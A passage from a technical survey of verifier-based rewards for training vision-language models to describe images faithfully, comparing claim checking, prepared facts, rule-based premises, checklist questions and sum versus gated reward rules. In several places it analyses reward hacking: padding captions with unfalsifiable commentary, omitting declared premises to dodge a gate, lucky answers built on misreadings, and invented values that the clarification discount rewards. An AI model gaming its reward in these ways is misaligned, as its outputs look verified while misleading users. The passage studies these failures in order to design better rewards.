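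The weak gain in correctness may be partly due to the judge. A long caption contains many more than five facts, so either each piece holds several facts or some facts go unchecked. The scale is also hard to apply consistently. In the prompt published with *CCCaption*, the example image shows a brown dog running on grass. "A small brown dog on the grass" gets 3 out of 5, while "A small brown dog ran freely across the grass" gets 1, the same score as "A white cat sitting on the floor."

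Without a rule on length, BalCapRL's captions became 38% shorter than the untrained model's, even though its reward included recall. An upper limit alone did not help. Ye and colleagues solved this by adding a reward for clear and fluent writing that counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. Captions then became 55% longer than the untrained model's. With that rule in place, removing the recall reward lowered the score by only 0.2 points on DCScore, a benchmark that checks claims for correctness and completeness. The minimum length apparently did more than the recall reward to keep captions complete.

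The pointability condition mattered far more. Without it, training lowered the 3B model's DCScore from 43.3 to 39.2, whereas the full method raised it to 52.0. The model had learned to fill captions with safe commentary. It described a picture of three stone blocks as "a serene and contemplative scene" whose arrangement created balance and harmony. A judge is unlikely to mark such claims false, and a model can produce any number of them, so it can raise its precision without identifying details in the image.

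The condition also rejects some useful inferences. The training prompt gives "happy" and "family" as examples of claims that fail. For evaluation, Ye and colleagues relaxed the rule so that a claim also passes if someone could point to clear evidence for it, such as puddles for "the road is wet."

The way the scores are combined also affects how well the model learns. BalCapRL computes a separate advantage for precision, recall and writing quality, scales each by its own spread within the group, and then adds them. Plain GRPO adds the scores first, so a caption with precision 0.9 and recall 0.3 is treated the same as one with those values reversed. When Ye and colleagues switched to plain GRPO, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all three of their benchmarks.

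Their comparison with CapRL shows what each kind of verifier encourages. All three models below start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. CaptionQA measures how well a reader answers questions from the caption, and in CapArena a judge chooses between captions from different models.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 |

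Each method does best on the benchmark closest to its own reward. CapRL's captions were about three times as long as the untrained model's, while BalCapRL's were about a third longer. This difference in length probably explains much of the gap on CapArena.

Claim checking takes a lot of computation. BalCapRL trains on about 90,000 images with eight captions each, so GPT-4o-mini has to analyze roughly 720,000 captions. Training the 3B model took 37 hours on eight B200 GPUs. A stronger judge made almost no difference to the 3B model, but replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4 raised the 7B model's CapArena score from 28.5 to 41.7.

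### Comparing with facts prepared in advance

A strong model can examine each image once, before training, and write down what the image shows. During training, a text-only judge compares the policy model's output with those notes. Neither of the next two methods requires the policy model to write a separate description, so the judge reads its whole output, including the reasoning.

*Perception-R1* starts from worked solutions. A proprietary vision-language model solves each training problem, and the researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. A language model then extracts the visual facts that the solution relies on, such as "GE = 10" or "GE is perpendicular to DF" for a geometry diagram. During training, the judge decides for each fact whether the policy model's output reflects it, and the perception reward is the share that it does:

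$$r_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j$$

Here $m$ is the number of facts, and $o_j$ is 1 if the output reflects fact $j$ and 0 if not. The total reward is a weighted sum of this score and the usual rewards for the answer and format, plus a penalty for repetition. Because the facts come from a solution, they cover what is needed to solve the problem and leave out details such as the color of a line. The researchers needed only 1,442 training problems.

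This reward measures recall but not precision. An output that states all the listed facts and adds an invented one still gets the full perception reward. The invented fact lowers the total reward only if it leads to a wrong answer.

In *PaLMR*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) prepare two references for each of 4,728 training examples. Google's Gemini writes the first, a structured description of the image that lists objects, attributes and spatial relations. The second, called the reference response, is the best of several solutions from the policy model. During training, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B judges whether a new output is more faithful to Gemini's description than the reference response is. If it is not, a hard gate sets the whole reward to zero.

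Li and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because scoring outputs one at a time worked poorly. The judge was accurate on nearly correct outputs but unreliable on partly correct ones, which are common during training. In a test on 100 geometry responses, pairwise judgments matched those of human annotators much more often.

However, when verification compares an output with a reference response, an output with a misread label can pass if the reference contains a worse mistake. If both are free of errors and the judge prefers neither, the formula gives the new output 0. The reference response also stays the same while the policy model improves, so the test probably becomes easier over the 20 passes through the data.

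The fairest comparison for PaLMR's check is with a model that Li and colleagues trained on the same data with ordinary GRPO. The check helped most with the fault it targets. PaLMR scored 70.9 on HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, against 66.7 for the GRPO model and 63.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training. It gained 1.1 to 1.6 points on three other benchmarks and lost 0.3 on MathVista.

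### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

The annotations in *Perception-R1* were 96% accurate when the researchers checked them by hand. If errors are independent, a problem with five facts has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Keeping only solutions with correct answers doesn't remove these errors, since a strong model can misread a diagram and still answer correctly.

Suppose the reference lists four mugs on the desk when there are only three. A description with the correct count then loses reward, and one that also counts four gains it. The policy model never sees the reference, so isolated errors mostly add noise. Systematic errors are worse, because if the model that writes the references regularly miscounts partly hidden objects, the policy model can learn to do the same.

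The effect of an omission from the reference depends on the scoring rule. If the reference leaves out a notebook that is visible in the image, a reward for covering listed facts gives no credit for mentioning it. But a judge that treats the reference as complete will reject the notebook as an invention, which penalizes the policy model for a correct detail. BalCapRL reduces this risk by giving its judge the image as well as the reference.

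A recall reward based on weak reference captions can be worse than no recall reward. When Ye and colleagues replaced the GPT-5-mini captions with older ones by GPT-4V, DCScore fell from 52.0 to 46.8, while removing the recall reward lowered it only to 51.8. The model trained with the older captions also did worse on CaptionQA than the one trained without the recall reward, though slightly better on CapArena.

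### Fixed rules over structured facts

The checks so far use a model to judge whether two pieces of text agree. If both follow a fixed format, ordinary code can compare them. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Grounding the Score* with EVPV-PRM, a process reward model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They use it to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy model, but its score could serve as a training reward.

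The method has four steps:

1. The policy model writes a solution and declares, for each step, the visual fact it depends on, such as "the radius is 2," or declares that it depends on none.
2. A separate 7B model extracts facts from the image once per question. Each fact is a number, a relation such as "perpendicular," or a structure such as "a cone on top of a cylinder," with a confidence between 0 and 1.
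3. Fixed rules give each declared premise a support score $p_j$. A number that matches an extracted one gets that fact's confidence, and a well-formed premise with no match gets 0. A premise too vague to interpret gets 0.5.
4. The support scores combine into one reliability score for the solution, which scales the reward of every step that depends on the image.

The reliability score $r$ is a geometric mean over the $M$ premises, and the scaling factor $\alpha$ is a smooth gate around 0.5:

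$$r = \Big[(p_1 + \epsilon)(p_2 + \epsilon)\cdots(p_M + \epsilon)\Big]^{1/M} \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(r - 0.5)}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ (one millionth) keeps one unsupported premise from making $r$ exactly zero. Suppose a solution has three premises with support of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. Then $r$ is 0.92, and the visual steps keep 98% of their reward. If the third premise has no support, $r$ falls to about 0.01, and every visual step keeps less than 1% of its reward, even if it reads the image correctly. Steps that don't depend on the image keep their full reward.

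Rules are consistent but miss some errors. The rule for numbers accepts any value within 15%, so it would pass the misread bar in the revenue chart, where the model read 68 instead of 60. The rule for relations compares only the names involved, so "AB is longer than CD" and "CD is longer than AB" get the same support.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the method depends on the extracted facts by randomly changing a growing fraction of the fields while keeping the solutions and the scoring procedure fixed. They measured how well the system separated correct from incorrect steps on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with a label for each step. For every judge they tried, performance fell steadily as they changed more fields, though the drop was mild at low levels. This is good evidence that accurate facts matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling rule, because at least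 some of the judges also used the facts as evidence when they scored the steps.

Other variants show that wrong facts do more harm than missing ones. The full system scored 67.5 on the benchmark's main measure, compared with 62.1 without extracted facts and 59.8 with the facts shuffled. A variant that dropped some facts scored only 35.8. Wang and colleagues attribute this to incomplete evidence, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the much smaller loss from removing all the facts.

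The extractor makes frequent errors but is accurate enough to be useful. On 534 images, annotators found that 82% of its facts were correct and that it captured 92% of the facts needed for the solution. Facts about relations were the least accurate, with 74% correct.

The method helped larger models more when used to choose among answers. Using it to pick the best of eight solutions from InternVL2.5-38B raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 45.4% to 55.2%, compared with 50.7% for VisualPRM, an earlier process reward model. With the 8B version, the two methods were nearly equal, at 41.7% for this method and 41.4% for VisualPRM.

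Training on this score would give the policy model an incentive to leave out visual premises, because it reports its own premises and the gate doesn't apply to a step that declares none. In an audit of 1,780 steps, models without this incentive still failed to declare a visual premise in 5.9% of the steps that needed one.

### Asking questions instead of checking prose

PEARL, the method in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, avoids the difficulty of judging prose by checking short answers about the image instead of a description. Before training, GPT-4.1 turns each problem into a checklist of simple questions about the image, with answers such as a count or a label. During training, the policy model is given the image and answers the whole checklist without reasoning first. A rule marks the answers, so this check needs no judge.

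The policy model answers the checklist five times, and $\bar{R}_p$ is the average share of correct answers. If $\bar{R}_p$ is zero, training skips the reasoning rollouts for that problem. Otherwise, it runs them and multiplies the resulting advantages by $\min(\bar{R}_p, 0.5)$.

The skipping rule is lenient. With four questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 is enough to continue, although the factor of 0.05 makes the reasoning update very small. A model that gets half of the answers right receives the same factor as one that gets them all right, so the incentive to do better comes from a second, smaller update, which rewards correct answers to the checklist.

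PEARL gives every reasoning rollout for a problem the same factor, so it can't distinguish a careful solution from a lucky one. In the revenue example, the rollout that misreads a bar but still answers correctly would get the same positive advantage as the accurate one. A check on the description measures whether the model read the image correctly in that output, whereas PEARL measures its ability to do so.

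The method still improves results. Its researchers started from ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and added the parts in turn, measuring average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks:

| Configuration | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| Adding the checklist reward | 45.8 |
| Changing the data filter and removing a penalty on drift from the original model | 46.7 |
| Adding the skipping rule and the scaling factor | 47.9 |

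The checklist reward and the gate both helped, with the gate adding 1.2 points. PEARL also raised the average of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 62.0 to 63.5, whereas GRPO alone lowered it to 61.1.

The researchers also built a longer checklist from detailed descriptions of the images. The model trained on it averaged 45.5, while the model trained on the shorter checklist, which was based on the problems, averaged 47.9. For a model that has to solve problems, questions about the relevant details worked better than questions about everything in the image, though a general captioner may need the broader questions.

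### Choosing among the checks

| Check | What it needs | Main cost in training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole description | a strong image-seeing judge | one judge call per description | which statement is wrong; single errors in long text |
| One verdict per claim | an image-seeing judge, and a reference for recall | splitting the description and judging each claim | omissions, if the reward lacks recall or a minimum length |
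| Prepared facts | a strong model to annotate every image | one or more text-only judge calls per output | errors in the facts; invented extras, if only coverage counts |
| Rules over structured facts | a trained extractor and premises in a fixed format | one extraction per question | undeclared premises; small numerical errors |
| Perception questions | short questions with known answers | a second set of rollouts, partly offset by skipped ones | false statements in the reasoning itself |

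Checking claims against the image is the best-supported choice for open-ended captions of photographs, provided the reward also discourages very short captions. For mathematics and diagrams, where a few facts decide the answer, prepared facts or perception questions take less work to check and keep the reward focused on what is needed to solve the problem. Rules work best when the facts are mostly numbers and the tolerance matches the precision the task requires.

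## Setting the reward: sum, soft gate or hard gate

The verifier accepts or rejects a description, and this verdict has to be combined with the reward for the answer. The main choice is how much reward to give a right answer when the description fails. *More Than the Final Answer* (Virginia Tech, Adobe Research and Apple) compares the options most directly. It keeps the model, the judge and the training data fixed and changes only the rule that combines the two scores.

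### How PeRL-VL checks a description

In PeRL-VL, the policy model writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. GPT-4o receives the image, the problem and the description. It scores each sentence of the description and explains each score, then gives an overall outcome. The outcome is 1 if every sentence is correct and unambiguous and the description as a whole is enough to solve the problem without the image, and 0 otherwise.

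This check requires a description to be both faithful and sufficient. A description that lacks either gets 0, so the reward doesn't indicate which one was missing.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy model for 100 steps on about 80,000 problems, with 16 rollouts per question. They did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

### The formulas

Let $f$, $a$ and $d$ be 1 if the format, the answer and the description pass, and 0 if not. The summed reward is

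$$r_{\text{sum}} = 0.1f + 0.45a + 0.45d$$

and the gated reward is

$$r_\gamma = 0.1f + 0.9\,[\gamma a + (1-\gamma)\,a d]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of the answer's reward that the model keeps when its description fails. The hard gate sets $\gamma$ to 0 and the soft gate sets it to 0.5. At $\gamma = 1$ the description has no effect, which gives the outcome-only reward. One sentence in the paper mistakenly calls $\gamma = 1$ the hard gate, but the results tables and the list of settings both use 0.

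With $\gamma = 0.5$, the soft gate's formula becomes $0.1f + 0.45a + 0.45ad$. The one difference from the summed reward is that the description adds its 0.45 only if the answer is also right.

### One group of rollouts under each rule

If all four rollouts for the revenue question are in the correct format, their rewards under the hard gate are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.325, so the first rollout has an advantage of 0.675 and the others have −0.225 each. The table gives each reward with its advantage in parentheses, rounded to two decimals.

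| Rollout | Description | Answer | Outcome-only | Sum | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | verified | right | 1 (+0.45) | 1 (+0.45) | 1 (+0.56) | 1 (+0.68) |
| B | rejected | right | 1 (+0.45) | 0.55 (0) | 0.55 (+0.11) | 0.1 (−0.23) |
| C | verified | wrong | 0.1 (−0.45) | 0.55 (0) | 0.1 (−0.34) | 0.1 (−0.23) |
| D | rejected | wrong | 0.1 (−0.45) | 0.1 (−0.45) | 0.1 (−0.34) | 0.1 (−0.23) |

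Only the hard gate makes the lucky answer in rollout B less likely. The soft gate still reinforces it slightly, and the sum has no effect on it, so the sum is stricter than the soft gate on this rollout.

Both gates give rollout C the same reward as D, which got everything wrong, so training with either gate makes C's accurate description less likely. Only the sum rewards an accurate description followed by a wrong answer.

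These signs depend on the rest of the group. Let $u$ be the share of rollouts that pass both checks and $v$ the share with a right answer but a rejected description. Under a gate, the lucky answers have a positive advantage when

$$\gamma > \frac{u}{1 - v}$$

In the group above, $u$ and $v$ are both 0.25 and the threshold is one third, so a soft gate with $\gamma = 0.5$ reinforces B. If half of the rollouts passed both checks, the threshold would be two thirds and the same gate would discourage B. A soft gate with a fixed $\gamma$ therefore gets stricter as the model improves. With the sum reward, a rollout that passes exactly one check has a positive advantage when more rollouts fail both checks than pass both.

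### When no rollout passes both checks

Now replace rollout A with a second D. Under the hard gate, every reward is 0.1, so the question provides no training signal.

| Rollout | Sum | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: rejected description, right answer | +0.23 | +0.34 | 0 |
| C: verified description, wrong answer | +0.23 | −0.11 | 0 |
| D: both wrong | −0.23 | −0.11 | 0 |
| D: both wrong | −0.23 | −0.11 | 0 |

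The soft gate does produce an update here, but it harms perception. The rollout with the lucky answer scores highest in the group, so training reinforces its misreading and discourages the accurate description in C. The sum reinforces both of these partly correct rollouts. On questions that are still too hard for the model, only the sum makes accurate descriptions more likely.

How often this happens depends on the model and the group size. If the model answers 30% of the time correctly and a third of those answers follow a verified description, 10% of rollouts pass both checks. With 16 rollouts per group, 19% of groups then have no rollout that passes both, while only 0.3% have no correct answer. With five rollouts, the figures are 59% and 17%. A verifier that rejects good descriptions increases the share of groups in which no rollout passes both checks.

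Other designs handle groups without a signal differently. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) drops a group from the update when its rewards are almost identical. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* keeps a group if either the answers or the perception questions have a mix of successes and failures. This works because its perception reward has a separate update, which PeRL-VL's hard gate lacks.

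### What each rule achieved

The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks and averaged accuracy over eight sampled answers per question. MMMU covers college-level subjects, and MMBench is a general multiple-choice test.

| Training reward | MathVista | MMMU | MMBench | OCRBench | HallusionBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 57.78 | 48.15 | 82.90 | 80.20 | 43.80 | 62.57 |
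| Outcome-only | 64.15 | 51.42 | 83.20 | 85.13 | 37.67 | 64.31 |
| Sum | 65.45 | 50.80 | 83.20 | 86.30 | 47.33 | 66.62 |
| Soft gate | 65.80 | 52.09 | 84.15 | 86.56 | 46.12 | 66.94 |
| Hard gate | 66.11 | 52.11 | 84.29 | 86.16 | 47.22 | 67.18 |

The hard gate has the best average, 2.87 points above outcome-only training. The sum alone gains 2.31 points, so checking the description accounts for about 80% of the improvement and gating adds the remaining 0.56 points. The paper concludes that the stricter link between description and answer is critical, but a difference this small doesn't support that claim, especially since the tables don't show how much results vary across repeated training runs.

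Most of the benefit is on HallusionBench. Outcome-only training lowered that score by about six points, while all three rules with a description check raised it above the untrained model's. The sum did slightly better there than either gate. On the other four benchmarks, outcome-only training averaged 70.98, the sum 71.44, the soft gate 72.15 and the hard gate 72.17. So the gates may help somewhat more with ordinary questions than with hallucination, but all of these gains are small.

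The results for a 3B model are similar but more extreme. Its HallusionBench score fell from 48.00 to 28.32 with outcome-only training and rose to 51.82 with the hard gate. The two methods' averages on the other four benchmarks differed by only 0.6 points. On five further benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 54.37 with the hard gate and 53.69 without a description reward.

The HallusionBench scores are hard to interpret. The benchmark asks yes-or-no questions, and the paper describes its scores as accuracy over all of them. If that is right, random guessing would beat every score in the table. Either the scoring was stricter than the paper states, or many answers failed for reasons unrelated to perception, such as their format. In PaLMR, outcome-only training raised the same model's HallusionBench score, so such training does not always cause the drop seen in PeRL-VL's baseline.

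The gates also did not make the model more reliable on every measure. On MathVista, the hard-gate model answered 70.5% of questions correctly in at least four of eight attempts, compared with 68.9% for the sum and 67.8% for outcome-only training. But it got all eight attempts right on only 42.0% of questions, below the sum's 44.0% and the soft gate's 44.3%.

### How much the description reward itself contributed

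The outcome-only baseline also differs from the other models in that it wrote only reasoning and an answer, without the description the others had to write. Some of the 2.31 points may therefore come from describing the image first, regardless of the reward.

Another result in the paper makes this plausible. The researchers had GPT-4o write solutions in the description-reasoning-answer format for the whole training set, then trained the base model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. That model scored 52.30 on HallusionBench, higher than under any of the three description rewards, although its five-benchmark average was only 64.88. Imitation also transfers some of GPT-4o's knowledge, so the HallusionBench score can't be attributed to the format alone.

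MoCA tests the reward more cleanly because all its trained versions wrote explicit perception blocks. When Wang and colleagues added a summed perception reward to the answer reward, scores rose by 2.0 to 3.4 points on three perception benchmarks and by 0.8 to 2.2 on document benchmarks, but fell by 0.3 to 0.7 on reasoning benchmarks. The average over all nine benchmarks rose from 57.7 to 58.9. Vision-SR1's test also found that the format did little without the reward. The description reward therefore probably has an effect of its own, but its size in PeRL-VL is unknown.

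### Right answers with wrong solutions

To see whether the models still reached right answers by faulty routes, the researchers took reasoning from the training rollouts and had GPT-4o check each step against the image. Among rollouts with a right answer, this is the share whose solution it judged wrong:

| Training reward | Right answer, wrong solution |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 41.37% |
| Sum | 33.41% |
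| Soft gate | 34.46% |
| Hard gate | 33.23% |

The description check reduced the share by about eight points, and it made almost no difference whether the reward used a sum or a hard gate. If withholding the reward from lucky answers were the main cause of the improvement, the hard gate should have done clearly better.

GPT-4o was both the judge during training and the auditor afterward, so the models may have learned to write in a way that it accepts. It judged the descriptions in training and the reasoning in the audit, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The audit also looks lenient. GPT-4o found no fault in about a third of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, even though its prompt included the correct answer. A few of these solutions may have been sound except for a slip in the last line.

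Even with the hard gate, a third of the right answers came with a faulty solution. One reason is that the gate checks only the description, so the model can describe the image correctly and then reason badly. Another is that the model still has access to the image while it reasons. In one example published as a success, the trained model's description of a financial table lists the row headings but none of the figures, yet the reasoning uses those figures. Gating links only the rewards, so the answer can still come directly from the image, although the paper says that gating enforces a causal link between perception and reasoning.

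### The policy model as its own judge

GPT-4o is much stronger than the model it judged. To find out how much that matters, the researchers repeated the hard-gate run with Qwen2.5-VL-7B judging its own descriptions. Unlike the reader in Vision-SR1, this judge could see the image.

| Judge | MathVista | MMMU | MMBench | OCRBench | HallusionBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description check | 64.15 | 51.42 | 83.20 | 85.12 | 37.67 | 64.31 |
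| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.33 | 51.08 | 83.50 | 85.80 | 40.22 | 65.19 |
| GPT-4o | 66.11 | 52.11 | 84.29 | 86.16 | 47.22 | 67.18 |

Self-judging produced about 30% of the gain that GPT-4o did. The paper reports that self-judging improved on outcome-only training on every benchmark, but its MMMU score was slightly lower. On HallusionBench, outcome-only training lowered the score from the untrained model's 43.80, and self-judging recovered less than half of that loss, reaching 40.22.

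The researchers take the result as evidence that checking a description is easier than writing one. That may be true, but a model that misreads a bar while describing a chart is likely to misread it again while checking. They recommend, but did not test, regularly updating the judge with the policy model's latest weights. For a team that mainly wants to reduce hallucinations, these results favor a stronger judge over a stricter gate, because changing the judge moved the HallusionBench score by seven points, compared with about one for changing the reward rule.

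### Other comparisons of sums and gates

PaLMR provides a second direct comparison, with a different verifier. Li and colleagues trained the 7B model with their hard gate and with two alternatives. One was a weighted sum, with 0.7 for the answer, 0.2 for the visual check and 0.1 for format. The other kept the usual answer and format reward and added a bonus of 0.5 when the answer and the visual check both passed, which works like a soft gate. On the four benchmarks reported for all the rules, the average scores were 60.95 for ordinary GRPO, 61.43 for the sum, 61.60 for the bonus and 61.93 for the hard gate.

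The order is the same as in PeRL-VL, and the differences are again small. The hard gate did best on MMStar, a general visual test, and worst of the three on MathVerse's image-only problems. Accuracy on MathVerse rose steadily during training with the gate but fluctuated with the other two rules. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the gate barely improved on ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reference responses, which came from a weaker model and no longer helped the judge tell good outputs from better ones.

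Work on text reports larger effects, but there the gate is usually reversed, so that extra credit depends on a right answer. In *H$^2$R* (2026), a mathematics model receives 0.6 for a right answer and up to 0.4 more for its intermediate steps, but nothing for a wrong answer. *H$^2$R* calls this a hard gate, though in PeRL-VL's terms it is a soft one, since a right answer with poor steps keeps most of its reward. Accuracy was 45.65% with this rule, 41.30% when wrong answers could receive some credit for their steps, and 39.13% with no gate. All three figures are multiples of 1/46, so the test may have had only 46 questions, in which case the gaps are two questions and one question.

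*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding and multiplying two scores to train language models. One score is for passing a program's tests, and the other comes from a discriminator, a model that compares outputs with human demonstrations. In a number puzzle solved by writing code, cheating was easy to learn but easy for the discriminator to detect. Cheating solutions still earned a positive reward when the scores were added, but earned zero when they were multiplied. In bug fixing, the two rules performed about equally well. By the same logic, a hard gate on descriptions should be most useful when lucky answers are common and the verifier reliably catches the misreadings behind them.

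Adjusting the weights of a sum is a poor substitute for a gate. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. The models learned to stay within the limit first, because that was much easier than solving the problems, and their accuracy dropped. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. With their training method, granting the length reward only for right answers raised accuracy on the AIME competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A summed description reward carries the same risk if acceptable descriptions are much easier to produce than right answers.

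*Faithful GRPO* (2026) offers an alternative to sums and gates by treating visual grounding and consistent reasoning as constraints. The designer sets a required level for each instead of a fixed weight, and training raises a constraint's weight while the model falls short of that level and lowers it once the model reaches it. On seven spatial reasoning benchmarks, this cut the rate of inconsistent reasoning from 26.1% to 1.7% and raised accuracy by 2 points over standard GRPO. Nobody has compared this method with PeRL-VL's rules on the same model and data.

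### Choosing a rule in practice

The summed reward is a sensible default at the start of training, when few rollouts pass both checks. It achieved most of the measured benefit and gives useful feedback on questions the model can't yet answer. Its main weakness is that a high score can offset a low one.

With a paid judge, the gates cost less to run than a sum. When the answer is wrong, the judge's verdict on the description can't change the reward, so the program can skip the call. With PeRL-VL's settings, 100 steps would produce about 819,000 rollouts, if the batch size of 512 counts questions. If 60% of the answers were right, a gate would need about 490,000 judge calls, while a sum would need about 819,000.

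In PeRL-VL, the average training reward rose more slowly with the soft and hard gates than with the outcome-only and summed rules. Part of that difference comes from the formulas. If 60% of rollouts have right answers and 36% pass both checks, the same outputs average 0.64 under the outcome-only rule and 0.42 under the hard gate. Accuracy on held-out questions is therefore a better basis for comparing rules than the training reward.

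The researchers suggest, but did not test, starting with a soft gate and moving to a hard one by lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0 during training. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar schedule for a model that gives emotional support in conversations with images. Its reward began as a plain sum of format and response quality, then switched to a product. This product multiplies the average of three scores for understanding the user by the scores for strategy and response. The three scores are averaged because multiplying all five would make the reward too sensitive to noise. If every score is 0.8, multiplying all five gives only 0.33, while averaging the three first gives 0.51. FACES did better than earlier systems, but it changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much the schedule helped.

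The best time to switch depends on how often the model passes both checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, recommends gating but warns that an aggressive gate on a very hard task gives the model no initial signal to learn from. With 16 rollouts per question, a hard gate leaves 44% of groups without a complete success if 5% of rollouts pass both checks, but 3% if 20% do. A team can measure the pass rate before tightening the gate and keep the sum for questions where the rate stays low. If the model may clarify a rejected description, the reward can also depend on whether the description passed before or after clarification.

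## Running several turns and assigning credit between them

Basic GRPO gives the description, reasoning and answer in one output the same advantage, whether the reward is a sum or a gate. Separate turns can each have their own reward and comparison group, and frozen models, whose weights stay fixed, can take some of the turns. Training then updates the policy model only on text it wrote and treats a frozen model's text as context.

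In AC-RL (Gkountouras and Titov, 2025, *Clarification as Supervision*), a frozen reader can generate one request for a missing detail. PRCO (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing with You*) trains one model both to describe and to answer. MoCA keeps a single output but gives the description's tokens a different advantage from the other tokens.

| | AC-RL | PRCO | MoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in training | description, optional request and reply, answer | description, then answer | alternating blocks of description and reasoning, then answer |
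| Reader that tests the description | frozen 32B text-only model | the policy model in a second role | frozen 14B text-only model |
| Tokens updated | first description | descriptions and answers, with separate advantages | whole output, with an adjusted advantage for description tokens |
| Order at test time | description, then the reader's answer | description, then an answer with the image available | same single output |

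### A reader that can ask for one detail

An AC-RL training episode has up to four steps:

1. The policy model receives the image and the question and writes a description. Its prompt forbids it to answer.
2. The reader, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, receives the question and the description. It either answers or requests one specific detail. Its prompt tells it to make a request if any crucial detail is missing, and not to guess.
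3. If there is a request, a frozen copy of the original policy model looks at the image and replies.
4. The reader uses the reply to answer.

The reward depends on the answer and on whether the reader needed help:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer without clarification} \\ 0.7 & \text{right answer after clarification} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the description of the revenue chart gives the first three quarters as 40, 55 and 70 but omits the fourth. The reader requests the height of the fourth bar, the frozen copy replies "60", and the reader correctly answers "the third quarter". The description gets a reward of 0.7. It would have got 1 if it had included all four values.

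Training updates the model only through the tokens of the first description. If it also updated the model that replies, the reward could rise because the replies improved, which wouldn't help at test time, when the reader can't make requests. Freezing that model also simplifies the gradient. Gkountouras and Titov prove that the usual policy gradient remains unbiased with this three-level reward as long as the reader and the replies don't depend on the weights being trained. If they do, the gradient needs an extra term.

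The intermediate reward helps most when complete descriptions are rare. The next table compares it with a binary reward like RAPID's, which depends only on the reader's answer and allows no clarification. AC-RL rescales its advantages, so the numbers illustrate only the direction of each update.

| Description | Binary reward | Advantage | AC-RL reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.575 |
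| lacks one value | 0 | −0.25 | 0.7 | +0.275 |
| lacks most values | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.425 |
| misreads the chart | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.425 |

The binary reward gives the nearly complete description the same score as the two bad ones, while AC-RL reinforces it. As the model improves, AC-RL starts to discourage descriptions that still need clarification. If three descriptions in the group earn 1 and the fourth earns 0.7, the mean is 0.925 and the fourth has an advantage of −0.225.

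### When a complete description pays better

Whether the policy model gains by writing more depends on two accuracies. Let $c$ be the reader's accuracy after it has clarified a terse description, and $d$ its accuracy when it answers directly from a complete one. The terse description earns $0.7c$ on average and the complete one earns $d$, so completeness pays when

$$d > 0.7c$$

If accuracy after clarification is 60%, the terse description earns 0.42, and a complete description earns more once direct accuracy exceeds 42%. Without the discount, the threshold would be 60%, and training would do little to encourage fuller descriptions if the replies were reliably good.

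The discount can also reward guessing. Suppose the policy model can't read the fourth bar. If it omits the value, its expected reward is 0.42. If it invents a plausible value, the reader has no reason to make a request, and the expected reward is higher whenever the answer is right more than 42% of the time. In the revenue example, any invented value below 70 gives the right answer.

### What AC-RL achieved

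Gkountouras and Titov trained two small models on ViRL39K and tested them on seven benchmarks, mostly of visual mathematics, with no clarification allowed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Configuration | Average | DynaMath | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model answers alone, untrained | 34.64 | 13.40 | 24.20 |
| Untrained descriptions, 32B reader answers | 39.00 | 14.17 | 34.71 |
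| Descriptions trained with the binary reward | 40.27 | 17.56 | 33.45 |
| Descriptions trained with AC-RL | 43.39 | 24.75 | 33.22 |

Compared with untrained descriptions, the binary reward raised the score by 1.27 points and AC-RL raised it by 4.39. The largest gain was on DynaMath, which counts a problem as solved only if the system gets every variant of it right. Scores on WeMath fell slightly with both rewards. With InternVL3-2B as the policy model, AC-RL raised the average from 39.3 to 42.6.

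AC-RL probably beat the binary reward partly because fewer groups lacked a training signal. A group gives no signal when all eight descriptions earn the same reward. Late in training, this happened in about 31% of groups with AC-RL and 42% with the binary reward. But AC-RL adds the clarification turn and the discount together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes or whether 0.7 is the best discount.

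To see whether the descriptions had become more complete, Gkountouras and Titov allowed requests again and counted them:

| Measure | Binary reward | AC-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on MathVision | 40.69% | 28.95% |
| Requests on MathVerse | 49.57% | 30.28% |
| Accuracy change from allowing requests, MathVision | +2.89 | +0.95 |
| Accuracy change from allowing requests, MathVerse | +4.06 | −2.54 |

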